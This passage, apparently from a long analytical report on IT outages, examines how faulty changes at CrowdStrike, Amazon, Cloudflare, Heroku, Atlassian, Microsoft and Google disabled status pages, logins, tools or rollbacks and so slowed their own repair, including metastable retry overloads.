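The count includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so it makes the repair work look faster than it was. If a quarter of all sensors had gone down, the 3% still missing on 24 July would have been 12% of those that crashed. If only a tenth had gone down, it would have been 30%. CrowdStrike's percentages do not show which figure is closer to the truth, because they do not include the share of sensors that crashed. They also count a computer as recovered if someone wiped it and reinstalled everything.

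The 8.5 million figure is an estimate that Microsoft published the day after the outage without explaining its method. Outsiders can't check it against the crash reports that computers send to Microsoft, because Microsoft samples these reports and receives them only from customers who agree to share them.

CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to notice the fault, diagnose it and withdraw the file. Its customers then spent days reaching their computers and applying the repair. A company that judged its ability to recover by how fast it can withdraw a bad release would have left out those days of repair.

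### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike fixed the direct cause by correcting the number of inputs and adding a check to stop the sensor reading past the end of the list. It also began testing every field with a specific value instead of a wildcard. It now releases new patterns in stages and lets customers choose when and where to accept the channel files.

A staged rollout would very probably have caught the July file, which crashed computers soon after it arrived. It would be less useful against a fault that took a week to appear, and it leaves computers in the later groups without the newest protection for longer. CrowdStrike had justified its fast, frequent updates by the speed at which attackers change their methods, but it is not clear that this file was urgent. The company's *Technical Details*, written the day after the outage, describes the update as targeting malicious named pipes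 that attackers were already using. Its preliminary review, four days later, describes the update as a way to gather data on *possible* new techniques. If the file only gathered data, delaying it a few hours would have done customers almost no harm.

These changes make another mass crash less likely and reduce the number of computers it would affect. None of them helps CrowdStrike reach a computer that is already crashing during start-up.

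### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft went further and argued that security companies should keep only a small part of their software in the kernel, to collect data and block attacks, and do everything else, including reading new content files, in ordinary programs. Microsoft had already moved some of its own code out of the kernel, such as the code that reads font files. If the sensor had read Channel File 291 in an ordinary program, the bad memory read would probably have crashed only that program. Windows would have kept running, and the computer could have received the correction.

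In September 2024, Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* reported that Microsoft planned to give security companies more ways to work outside the kernel. CrowdStrike was willing to use them but doubted they would be enough. It wrote that "significant work remains" before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver, and that it had already moved functions out of the kernel as Windows allowed. It also had good reason to want its sensor to see malware that loads early and to resist intruders' attempts to switch it off.

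Both companies have an interest in the answer. Microsoft's kernel rules affect its rivals' products, and its Windows security chief, David Weston, acknowledged to CRN that it sells security software that competes with CrowdStrike's. Even so, the two positions are compatible on the point relevant to this outage, because a sensor can watch from the kernel without reading newly downloaded files there, and those files caused the crashes.

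### Repairing a computer that will not start

In November 2024 Microsoft also announced Quick Machine Recovery, a repair feature that it released in Windows 11 in 2025. With this feature, a computer that repeatedly fails to start opens the recovery environment, connects to the network and looks for a repair through Windows Update. The faulty driver is not running in that environment, so the computer no longer has to download the correction before the next crash.

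The feature works only if Microsoft has prepared a repair and the recovery environment can get online. At its release, Microsoft turned it on by default for Windows Home but left it off for Pro and Enterprise until an administrator enabled it. Most of the computers that crashed in July 2024 belonged to organisations, which typically use Pro or Enterprise. Administrators have sensible reasons to control what software reaches their machines, but those who leave the feature off will still have to repair computers by hand.

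The recovery environment can also break. On 14 October 2025, Microsoft released a monthly update for Windows 11 that stopped USB keyboards and mice from working in the recovery environment, though they still worked in Windows itself. Most users would not have noticed, because people rarely open the recovery environment until something else has gone wrong. Microsoft released a correction six days later, but a computer had to start Windows to install it in the usual way. If a computer with the October update failed to start during those six days, its user could have reached the recovery menu but been unable to select anything, and the 2024 instructions for deleting the CrowdStrike file would have failed. Quick Machine Recovery might still have worked if someone had already turned it on, since an automatic repair does not need a keyboard.

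## What is lost when status pages, logins and support run on the failed service?

A faulty CrowdStrike file crashed customers' computers, but the company could still publish repair instructions. A company that runs its status page, logins and support desk on the service it sells can lose all three when that service fails.

Engineers detect and diagnose faults through monitoring data, logs and customers' complaints, and they take longer to find the cause of an outage without them. If the outage also disables logins, consoles or the tools that send out changes, engineers may know the cause and be unable to remove it. Staff tell customers about the outage through status pages, email and support tickets. Losing the status page usually doesn't slow the repair, but it leaves customers unsure whether the fault is their own, and they may spend hours searching their own systems or begin an emergency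 move to another provider.

### Amazon's status page in 2017

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) stores files for other companies' websites and apps. On the morning of 28 February 2017, its billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 Pacific time, an employee following an established playbook ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), one of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended. These servers supported the index, which records where every file in the region is, and the placement system, which finds space for new files. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.

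Putting the servers back was therefore not enough to undo the command. Amazon had not fully restarted either system in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had become much larger since. Restarting the index and checking that its records were intact took longer than expected. S3 began returning files again at 12:26 p.m. and was working normally by 1:54 p.m., a little over four hours after the command.

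Amazon also runs a public dashboard that shows whether each of its services is working. Staff updated it through a console that depended on S3, so they could not change the status of any individual service. About half an hour into the outage, a customer reported on the outages mailing list that the S3 status was still green. Amazon posted updates on Twitter and in a banner across the top of the dashboard instead. It could update individual statuses again at 11:37, two hours after the command, although the notice copied to the list in *Amazon S3 down* (de Bruyn, 2017) gives the time as 11:35.

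The dashboard fault almost certainly did not delay the repair. Engineers did not need the dashboard to restart the index, and Amazon attributes the length of the outage to the restart and its safety checks. Nothing in Amazon's account suggests that engineers left the restart to work on the dashboard, which was fixed 49 minutes before S3 returned its first files and more than two hours before the outage ended. Customers did, however, go two hours without accurate status information. Several other Amazon services had failed along with S3, including the one that launches new rented servers, and customers could find out which only from a banner and a Twitter feed.

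Amazon changed the tool so it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. It also made the dashboard console run across several regions, so a fault in one region would not stop updates.

The dashboard still had trouble in two later outages. On 25 November 2020, Amazon added servers to Kinesis, its service for processing streams of data, which pushed every front-end server over an operating-system limit. The Kinesis failure broke Cognito, Amazon's user login service, which the tool for updating the dashboard needed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) describes a backup tool with very few dependencies, which worked. But it was more manual and less familiar to support staff, so updates were still late. Amazon responded by training staff on it regularly. On 7 December 2021,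 network congestion interfered with the dashboard's switch to its standby region, and updates did not work until about 50 minutes into the outage.

After each outage, Amazon addressed the weakness it had found, and the next outage exposed another. A status page depends on the servers that display it and on everything its editors need to change it, including their login and their network.

### Repairing a network without monitoring data

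The 2021 outage also shows the harm in losing the ability to monitor a fault. Amazon runs its monitoring, internal name servers and some other basic services on an internal network, separate from the main network that carries customers' applications. At 7:30 a.m. Pacific time, an automatic process added capacity to a service on the main network. This unexpectedly set off a surge of connections from the internal network, which overwhelmed the devices that join the two networks.

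The congestion cut off the real-time monitoring data that AWS's operators would have used to find its source (AWS, 2021). They turned to logs, found errors in the internal name servers, and moved the name-server traffic off the congested devices by 9:28 a.m. This fixed the errors and helped several services, but the congestion remained, and the operators still had no monitoring data. The devices fully recovered at 2:22 p.m., almost seven hours after the outage began.

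Amazon gives three reasons for the slow progress. Its operators could not see the problem properly, and the systems they use to send out changes ran on the same congested network. They also worked very cautiously, because many customers' applications were still running normally and a careless change might have broken them. Amazon does not say how much of the delay each reason caused, and the three are connected. Operators who can't see the effect of a change have good reason to make changes slowly, so better monitoring would probably have saved more than the time spent finding the problem.

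### Cloudflare's staff and their own security products

Both of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025 cut off access, and Cloudflare also misdiagnosed the first. On 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. A query that built a file for its bot-detection product then returned many entries twice, which doubled the file's size. The software handling customers' traffic could accept at most 200 entries from this file, and Cloudflare normally used about 60 (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). When the oversized file arrived, the software failed instead of ignoring it, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

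Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, but the permission change had reached only part of the database, so some versions were good and others bad. The network recovered and failed again as good and bad versions arrived, and some staff thought an attack was under way. Cloudflare's status page then went down too. This was a coincidence, since the page ran entirely on other companies' equipment, but some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page. Down Detector, a site that tracks outages, was also briefly unreachable, according to Help Net Security's *Internet slowly recovers after far-reaching Cloudflare outage* (2025).

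Cloudflare was right to host its status page elsewhere, because a page that doesn't depend on the service it reports on is usually much more useful. But staff also treat a status page as evidence about the fault, so if the page happens to fail at the same time as the service, its failure looks like part of the same fault.

Engineers first investigated Workers KV, a storage service that many other Cloudflare products use, because its errors were the earliest symptom. They were confident that the bot-detection file was the cause by 13:37 UTC, about two hours after customers first saw errors at 11:28. They tested an older version of the file and had it running everywhere by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare later put this at two hours and ten minutes.

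The outage also broke Access, the Cloudflare product that checks who may enter a company's internal applications. People already logged in could carry on, but most new logins failed from the start of the outage until 13:05. Cloudflare's own staff also depended on its security products, but in his account published the same day, Prince attributed the slow repair to the mistaken diagnosis and did not mention locked-out staff. A month later, Cloudflare acknowledged the staff lockout and said circular dependencies had also slowed the repair. It has not said how many minutes this added. The lockout was probably the smaller problem in November, because engineers spent two of the three hours looking for the cause.

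Lost access probably mattered more on 5 December. Cloudflare was gradually raising a size limit in its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so staff turned the tool off with a kill switch that took effect across the whole network within seconds. They had used the switch many times, but never on this type of rule, and it triggered an error that had gone unnoticed in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic began returning errors.

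Cloudflare (2025) reports that the change went out at 08:47, automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and staff reversed the change at 09:11. The reversal took one minute to reach the whole network. Cloudflare says it identified the problem shortly after the change, so staff probably spent most of the 21 minutes between the alert and the reversal reaching the tools and using them. If staff had reversed the change within five minutes of the alert, the outage would have lasted about nine minutes instead of 25.

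Customers were also locked out of Cloudflare's dashboard, where they change their settings. Its login page uses the company's own Turnstile to check that a visitor is human, and Turnstile failed in the November outage. Customers could still work if they were already logged in or had an API token, a stored key that lets a program give instructions without the login page. The rest could not get in, at what Cloudflare called "the moment of most need".

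The first part of the lockout lasted from 11:30 to 13:10 and ended when engineers let Workers KV bypass the failed software. The second lasted from 14:40 to 15:30, after the good file was in place, when a backlog of customers trying to log in overloaded the dashboard. Facebook and Rogers had limited the load while restoring their services because they feared a similar surge.

Cloudflare has since built backup ways for its staff to reach 18 key services.

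### A status page that showed no incident

Heroku, owned by Salesforce, runs other companies' applications on its platform in units called *dynos*. On 10 June 2025, an automatic operating-system update that should have been disabled ran on its servers and restarted their networking. An old script set up the network routes only when a server first started, so the routes did not come back, and dynos on the affected servers could no longer make outgoing connections.

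Heroku (2025) lists a third fault alongside the update and the script. Its internal tools and status page ran on the platform that had failed. Requests to the status page timed out, and Heroku (2025) explained in a follow-up that the page then looked as if there were no active incidents. This is worse than an error message, because a customer who sees a healthy status page will reasonably look for the fault in their own software.

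The trouble began at 06:00 UTC, but Heroku did not find a workaround for posting updates on X until 13:58, almost eight hours later. Its parent company, Salesforce, had posted a notice on its own status page at 07:17, according to a customer's timeline, but customers had to think to look there.

Heroku's engineers discovered at 11:54 that routes were missing, and at 13:42 they traced the problem to the update. Heroku blames the slow diagnosis on gaps in its tools and procedures. The search was probably also harder because the update came from a vendor's automatic process, and nobody at Heroku had decided to make a change. As at Rogers, the engineers did not at first know which change to reverse.

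After finding the cause, Heroku still needed the vendor to cancel the credential that allowed the updates, which took until 19:18. It began restarting dynos across the platform at 22:01, more than eight hours after the diagnosis, and declared the incident over at 05:50 the next morning. Heroku said that its broken tools "severely impaired" its response, but it has not separated the delay they caused from the time it spent waiting for the vendor.

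On 10 October 2025, Heroku began posting its incident notices on Salesforce's status site, which made it easier to inform customers during an outage. Ten days later, a fault at its cloud provider took down much of Heroku again. Heroku's *Incident Review* (2025) records complaints that updates were too infrequent and too vague, but it does not report that customers were unable to see them. For parts of the day, customers did lose the dashboard and the command-line tool for managing their applications, because Heroku's control plane was in the region that failed.

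### Atlassian's deleted customers

Atlassian sells Jira, Confluence and other software that companies use to plan and document their work. In April 2022, it set out to delete an old app from customers' sites because it had built the app's functions into one of its main products. The team requesting the deletion gave the team running it the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's identifiers. The deletion program accepted either kind without a warning. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April, the program deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

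Although Atlassian had reviewed and tested the script, the reviewers checked which function it called but not which identifiers it used. The test system did not contain those identifiers, so testing could not reveal the mistake. A first run on 30 real sites had succeeded because it used an earlier, correct list. As at Rogers and CrowdStrike, a previous success was weak evidence that a run with different inputs would work.

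Atlassian (2022) found that its monitoring had detected nothing, because the script deleted the sites through a standard procedure. A customer's support ticket gave the first sign of trouble at 07:46, eight minutes after the deletions began. Atlassian connected the ticket to the script at 08:53, almost an hour after the script had finished. If the script deleted sites at an even pace, stopping it when the ticket arrived would have saved about 575 of the 883 sites. Nobody could have reacted that quickly to a single complaint, but an alarm for an unusual number of deletions might have gone off by then.

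The same deletion made it hard for most affected customers to complain. Atlassian's support form required a login and the address of a working site, and they no longer had one. The script had also deleted the site administrators' contact details. Atlassian tried the billing and technical contacts it still held, but many were out of date, and compiling a reliable list took days. Some customers had also lost Opsgenie, which alerts on-call staff to problems, and Statuspage, which companies use to tell their own customers about outages.

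The lost contacts explain only part of Atlassian's silence. Atlassian first acknowledged the outage in a general public message on Twitter about 41 hours after the first deletion, although the deletion had not affected its Twitter account. It later said that it should have told the public much earlier. When Amazon lost its dashboard in 2017, it used Twitter during the repair.

Restoring all the sites took up to 14 days, mostly because Atlassian kept many customers' data in shared databases and had no automated way to restore several hundred sites without disturbing everyone else. It had good backups, and almost no customer lost more than five minutes of data. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch of sites. A second method reused the old identifiers and cut this to about 30 steps and 12 hours. The missing contacts may have added some time, since Atlassian asked customers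 to check their restored sites, but the outage would have lasted for days even if Atlassian had had the contacts.

Atlassian (2022) later introduced a contact form that works without a login. It also planned to suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, so that an administrator could still ask for it back.

### Customers who could not switch away

Customers can often escape an outage by sending visitors somewhere else, but they usually need the failed provider's control plane to do it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that many websites could not leave Cloudflare during the November outage because they could not reach its dashboard, because Cloudflare also ran their DNS, or both. In Amazon's 2021 outage, existing DNS entries kept working, but customers could not change them for seven hours, so a company with a spare copy of its website elsewhere could not redirect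 visitors to it through Amazon. CenturyLink's customers had the same trouble in 2020, when its routers kept advertising routes that the customers had asked it to withdraw.

Some websites switched away from Cloudflare during the outage, which left them without its filtering of malicious traffic for about eight hours. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told KrebsOnSecurity that attackers could see the switch in the sites' DNS records and would probably launch new attacks. He advised those companies to check whether anyone had broken in and still had access. Waiting out the outage may have been safer for sites that relied on Cloudflare to stop attacks their own software could not.

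Explo, which supplies data dashboards for other companies' products, ran its main service on Heroku and was almost completely stuck during Heroku's outage. Explo's *June 10th, 2025* (2025) puts the last successful request at 2:47 a.m. US Eastern time. Explo's alarms looked for failed requests, so they did not go off when requests stopped arriving at all. A separate automatic test did fail, but it only messaged the support team and did not page anyone. An employee noticed the problem at 3:26.

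Explo could not open a support ticket with Heroku because the outage had broken the ticket system, so it sent email. Its disaster recovery plan covered a failed service or a corrupted database, but assumed that staff could still get into Heroku. At 5:51, Explo looked into moving to Amazon's cloud and found that it could not reach its database, which Heroku managed and backed up. It regained access at 8:34 by trying repeatedly. Minutes later, the team realised that some of the passwords and keys its software needed existed only in Heroku, where nobody could read them.

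Explo's engineers rebuilt what they could and had a reduced version of the service ready on Amazon at 6:15 p.m. At 6:16, Heroku published instructions for stopping and restarting dynos with its command-line tool. Customers could not have followed them while that tool was unavailable. Explo's service came back at 6:27, after 15 hours and 40 minutes down, and the company never used the replacement.

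Explo committed to building that replacement at 8:35 a.m. and finished 9 hours and 40 minutes later. If it had kept a recent copy of its database outside Heroku, it could have started at 5:51 a.m. and finished at about 3:30 p.m., almost three hours before Heroku's fix. It might have finished even sooner with its own copy of the keys, which would have cost almost nothing to keep.

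## Why can a rollback fail when engineers still have access?

Engineers can have access to every machine, know which change caused the fault, and still be unable to undo it quickly. A rollback needs a saved state from before the fault, tools that still work, enough capacity to restart the service, and any data that the change deleted. Between June 2025 and February 2026, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare each had an outage that lasted longer because one of these was missing. Google's engineers had found the cause within 10 minutes and Amazon's within 50.

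### A saved configuration that contained the fault

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives visitors' requests for customers' websites, and for many of Microsoft's own services, at more than 210 locations around the world. Hundreds of thousands of customers set rules for their own traffic, and Front Door copies these rules to its servers. Customers expect a new rule to work everywhere within 5 to 10 minutes.

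Even at that speed, Microsoft released each change in stages. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes a protection system that moved a change to the next group of sites only if errors and delays stayed within strict limits. Once a change passed every stage, the system saved the resulting settings as the last known good configuration for automatic rollback.

On 29 October 2025, two versions of Front Door's control plane processed a series of customers' changes. The changes were valid, but together they produced metadata (the internal form of the customers' rules) that the servers could not handle. The servers loaded it without trouble, reported that they were healthy, and then began clearing the old settings from memory in the background. During this cleanup, a bug in the code that tracks which data is still in use crashed the servers. By then, the faulty settings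 had passed every check, spread across the whole network and entered the last known good configuration.

Microsoft first said that a software defect had let the change bypass the safety checks, according to an early statement quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025). In a later, more detailed account from December, Tiwari and colleagues, who run the service, wrote that the checks ran and the change passed them. If so, the problem is harder to fix than a bypass, because a health check that runs before the crash will pass a bad change every time.

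Front Door's checks had caught bad metadata three weeks earlier. Engineers then bypassed the checks while clearing the stuck metadata by hand, and on 9 October the fault reached live sites, mainly in Europe and Africa.

The outage of 29 October began at 15:41 UTC, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a customer's summary of Microsoft's findings. InfoQ's timeline shows that Microsoft blocked all further changes at 17:30 and began deploying a "last known good" configuration at 17:40, about two hours after the outage began. Microsoft cannot have deployed the newest saved copy unchanged, because that copy contained the fault. Microsoft's live updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2025), said that engineers were also making sure the faulty configuration did not start again.

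The December account does not say which settings the engineers restored. Mishra's *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure* reports that they removed the bad entries from the newest copy by hand instead of going back to an older one. Mishra writes that restoring an older copy risked overwhelming the sites that were still healthy, because they would have had to take in several versions' worth of differences. It would presumably also have discarded any rules that customers had changed since. Mishra cites no source and gives the wrong year for the outage, and the stated length of each repair phase does not fit InfoQ's timeline. The main claim is still plausible, because Microsoft has since added a one-click way to return to any earlier copy, which suggests that going further back was awkward in October. Whether they edited the newest copy or chose an older one, engineers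 had to work out which settings were safe, a decision that a last known good configuration is supposed to spare them.

### Why reloading took four and a half hours

Deploying good settings did not bring the servers back, because they first had to rebuild their working copies of those settings. On each Front Door server, a *master process* manages several worker processes, which handle visitors' requests. The bad metadata crashed the master, which crashed the workers too. A separate program translates each customer's rules into a compact file that the workers can read. Translating every customer's rules takes hours of computing, so each server caches the finished files locally.

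Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Azure Front Door* that a server that can reuse its cache recovers in about 60 minutes. On 29 October, a defect in the recovery process marked the whole cache as invalid. The translator then had to fetch and translate every customer's rules again, which took about 4.5 hours, and no worker could serve anyone until it finished.

Discarding a cache after a crash can be sensible, since something in it may have caused the crash, but here a small amount of bad metadata led the servers to discard a very large number of good files. Under this design, each additional customer also slowed recovery, even one with no visitors at the time.

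As servers failed, their traffic moved to healthy ones and overloaded some of them, according to a Microsoft statement quoted by The Stack. Microsoft therefore brought traffic back gradually during the reload. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) repeats the company's explanation that it did this deliberately to prevent overloading. Service began improving at about 18:30, and the outage ended at 00:05, after 8 hours and 24 minutes. It might have ended about three and a half hours sooner if the caches had survived and nothing else had delayed the repair.

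A locally saved copy of the settings works well if the copy is good. On 30 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, an overloaded control plane could not send settings to some of the gateways that link customers' own networks to Azure. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, each affected gateway loaded the last known good settings from its own storage and reconnected. All of them were back by 22:36 UTC, while Microsoft did not begin rolling back the change that had slowed the control plane until 01:15 the next day. The saved settings were good because the fault was in the delivery system and had not affected them.

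### Repair automation that locked itself

At Amazon, the automation that normally corrected bad settings had stopped working. DynamoDB is a database service that Amazon sells and also uses inside many of its other services. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, which returns the addresses of load balancers, the machines that pass requests on to the database. The set of load balancers changes constantly, so Amazon updates the DNS records automatically.

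AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a DNS Planner, which regularly writes a new plan listing load balancers and the share of traffic each should get, and a DNS Enactor, which applies the plan to each of DynamoDB's names. Three Enactors work independently, each in its own group of data centres, so that losing one group does not stop the updates. Amazon had given the Enactor few dependencies so that it could help the service recover "in any scenario".

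Late on 19 October 2025, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, two of the Enactors interfered with each other. The plan numbers below are invented, but the steps are Amazon's:

1. Enactor A picked up plan 100 and checked that it was newer than the plan in force. It then ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. Enactor B picked up plan 140 and quickly applied it to every name.
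3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced plan 140 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. Enactor B had finished its updates and was deleting plans much older than its own. It deleted plan 100, which was now in force for the main name.
5. The deletion removed every address from the record, so programs that looked up DynamoDB got an empty answer.

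Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when two processes overlap in a particular order. Amazon ran three Enactors to make updates more reliable, but running only one would have prevented this fault. If B had checked whether a plan was in use before deleting it, DynamoDB would probably have kept running on an outdated list until the next update replaced it.

The next update could not repair the record, though. With the active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Amazon does not explain in detail why, but an Enactor works by replacing the current plan with a new one, and the current plan no longer existed. The Planner could still write correct plans, but none could take effect until someone intervened by hand.

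DynamoDB's name stopped working at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified its DNS records as the source at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15, temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired important internal tools, which allowed the rest of the repair to proceed. All the DNS records were back at 2:25, and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the empty DNS answers they had stored.

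Finding the cause therefore took 50 minutes, and repairing it took another 107. Amazon does not say which tools had failed or why 70 minutes passed between repairing the tools and restoring the records. Because the tools were broken, this was partly a loss of access, as at Cloudflare a month later. But working tools alone would not have restarted the automatic updates. Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

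### Google's restart after the red button

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks requests to Google's cloud services against each customer's permissions and usage limits. On 29 May, Google had added code for a new kind of limit. It released the code region by region, but no region had the kind of policy that triggered the code. According to Google's incident report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the code had no proper error handling and no *feature flag*, a setting that lets a company turn on new code for a few users first.

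At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, Google inserted a policy change with blank fields into the database tables that Service Control reads. The code followed a reference that pointed to nothing (a *null pointer*) without checking it first, and crashed. Google copies policy data between regions almost at once because usage limits apply worldwide, so Service Control crashed in every region and crashed again each time it restarted. Google had released the code in stages, but this gave no protection because the policy that triggered the fault was not released in stages.

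According to Ventrata, a Google customer that reposted the report, engineers were working on the incident within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had a kill switch for the faulty code ready at about 25 minutes and had deployed it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began recovering first, and Cyber Security News reported that most regions were back within two hours.

Google's us-central1 region, one of its largest, took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Service Control runs as many separate copies, called tasks, and each task reads its policies from the regional database when it starts. When the kill switch stopped the crashes, so many tasks started at once that they overloaded the database. Tasks that could not read their policies tried again, adding to the load. Google had not programmed the tasks to use *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each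 one waits a random time before retrying and roughly doubles the wait after each failure. Engineers had to limit how fast tasks could start and send some reads to databases elsewhere.

The kill switch removed the fault but could not control how the tasks restarted. Facebook and Rogers had limited the load during their restarts, and Amazon's S3 index had taken hours to restart in 2017. Google's smaller regions restarted without this problem, so a test in one of them might have missed it.

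### Overload that outlasts its cause

An overload like this can continue after engineers have removed whatever started it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern *metastable failure*. A trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop, often made up of retries, keeps it there. The system may have run close to failure for months without any sign of trouble because it had enough capacity for ordinary days. The paper regards the loop as the true cause, since many triggers can start the same loop.

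Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Each caller that gets no answer in time tries twice more. A brief fault slows the service, so nearly all callers time out and retry, and demand rises to 700 × 3 = 2,100 requests a second. Engineers then remove the fault. The service can again handle 1,000 requests a second, but it uses much of that capacity on requests whose callers have already timed out. Those callers retry too, so demand stays at 2,100.

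Engineers could end this overload by admitting only 300 new requests a second. Even with two retries each, these add up to 900, which the service can handle. Once requests succeed the first time, the retries stop and the engineers can gradually admit the rest. Doubling the capacity to 2,000 would not end the overload. A rollback removes only the trigger, so by itself it may not help a system caught in such a loop.

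The DynamoDB outage led to a failure of this kind in EC2, the Amazon service that rents out virtual servers. A management system called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) keeps a *lease*, a short-lived record of control, on every physical machine that hosts these servers, and renews it every few minutes. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. EC2 does not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease.

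When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., DWFM began renewing leases on all the machines at once. There were so many that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted some of DWFM's machines to empty their queues. DWFM had renewed every lease by 5:28, about three hours after DynamoDB recovered, and the collapse had lasted longer than the DNS fault that triggered it.

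EC2 then had to work through a backlog of network settings for new servers, which took until 10:36, and Amazon did not lift the last of its limits until 1:50 p.m. Servers already running kept working, but a customer who needed new ones waited about 14 hours from the start of the outage, more than 11 of them after engineers had repaired DynamoDB's records.

### When the rollback is the trigger

On 2 February 2026, a Microsoft rollback started a second outage. An automatic workflow meant to block anonymous access to certain storage accounts also blocked accounts kept open so that virtual machines could download small set-up programs from them. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, customers in many regions could not create or scale virtual machines from 18:03 UTC.

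Microsoft's engineers disabled the workflow, tested the rollback in one region and then applied it region by region. At 00:07, they finished reopening some heavily used accounts in the East US region. A minute later, the identity service that Azure's machines use to authenticate began to fail. Work that had been waiting for hours had resumed all at once, and much of it needed this service. Failed requests were retried automatically. When East US was full, the routing system sent the retries to West US, which overloaded the service there too.

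Engineers added capacity by 00:50 and a larger amount by 02:00, but the retries absorbed both. At 03:55, they began removing all traffic from the service so that its machines could recover, and at 04:25 they began gradually restoring it. The backlog cleared at 06:05. The first outage had lasted about six and a half hours, and the second, which the rollback caused, lasted almost six. The rollback had followed good practice by moving one region at a time, but even one region's backlog was too much for the identity service. Engineers would have had to release the waiting work in smaller amounts, which would have slowed the rollback.

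Engineers can also end a metastable failure without reversing the change that started it. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft updated an internal service in its Swedish region, which emptied the service's caches at a busy time. Traffic to a second service, which looks up account settings for Azure's AI products, rose to about 20 times normal. That service soon could not open new connections to its database. Its automatic health check required a database connection, so copies that could not connect failed the check and were restarted. This put more load on the remaining copies until they failed too.

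Engineers could not roll back the update until they had found it. They had been reviewing recent deployments since 11:21 UTC, but did not trace the extra traffic to the update until 16:30, after the service had recovered. Microsoft records that they first tried adding copies, then computing power, with little effect. At 15:40, more than five and a half hours into the outage, they changed the health check so that it no longer needed the database. The restarts stopped, and the service had recovered by 15:58.

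Google's trouble in us-central1 looks similar, but its report does not establish whether the failure was metastable. The database might have recovered without help once enough tasks had read their policies, but Google's engineers could not have waited to see whether it would.

### Settings that no longer existed

A change that deletes data causes a different problem, because stopping the change doesn't restore the data. Cloudflare lets customers use their own blocks of internet addresses, called *prefixes*, on its network, and announces them to the rest of the internet through BGP. It also stores *service bindings*, which are records of which Cloudflare product should handle the traffic for each prefix.

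Cloudflare staff removed prefixes by hand when customers asked them to. Cloudflare wanted to automate risky manual steps like this as part of the programme it had begun after its two outages in late 2025. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task that was supposed to query a database for the prefixes awaiting deletion. The query named the right filter but left its value blank, and the server treated a blank value as no filter. It returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them.

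Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but not a task that made such changes automatically. Its test data also differed too much from the real data to reveal the fault. The task started at 17:56 UTC on 20 February and ran for 50 minutes before an engineer found and stopped it. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Withdrawing them all at that pace would have taken a little over three hours. Because the task withdrew them one after another, engineers had time to save about three-quarters of them, whereas Cloudflare's November outage had hit the whole network within seconds.

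Customers' options depended on how far the task had got with their settings. Most had lost only the announcement and still had their bindings. From 19:19 they could follow Cloudflare's instructions and switch the announcement back on themselves in its dashboard, which they had been locked out of in November. Others had also lost some of their bindings and could restore only some of their prefixes. Cloudflare's engineers reversed the withdrawal of 800 prefixes at about 20:20. Tuber and Trumic do not say how many customers had already restored theirs.

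That left about 300 prefixes whose bindings the task had deleted from Cloudflare's servers. Their owners could not switch the prefixes back on because no product was attached to them. Engineers began recovering the deleted records from the database at 19:44. They started sending the rebuilt settings to every machine in Cloudflare's network at 21:08 and finished at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic say the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

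Cloudflare kept customers' chosen settings and the settings its network was using in the same database, so the task changed both at once. The engineers had no separate record of what each customer had wanted, so they had to work from snapshots of the database. Restoring a whole snapshot would presumably also have undone any changes that unaffected customers had made since it was taken. Atlassian faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in 2022. Cloudflare's rebuilding took about four hours and 15 minutes after the engineer stopped the task, five times as long as the task had run.

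## How common is the pattern, and how much time does it add?

No one appears to have published a count of faulty changes that blocked their own repair. Researchers have counted related figures, such as how many outages began during a change and how often engineers ended an outage by rolling back. Operators have published times for individual incidents, which give some idea of the delay.

### Slow repairs at Meta

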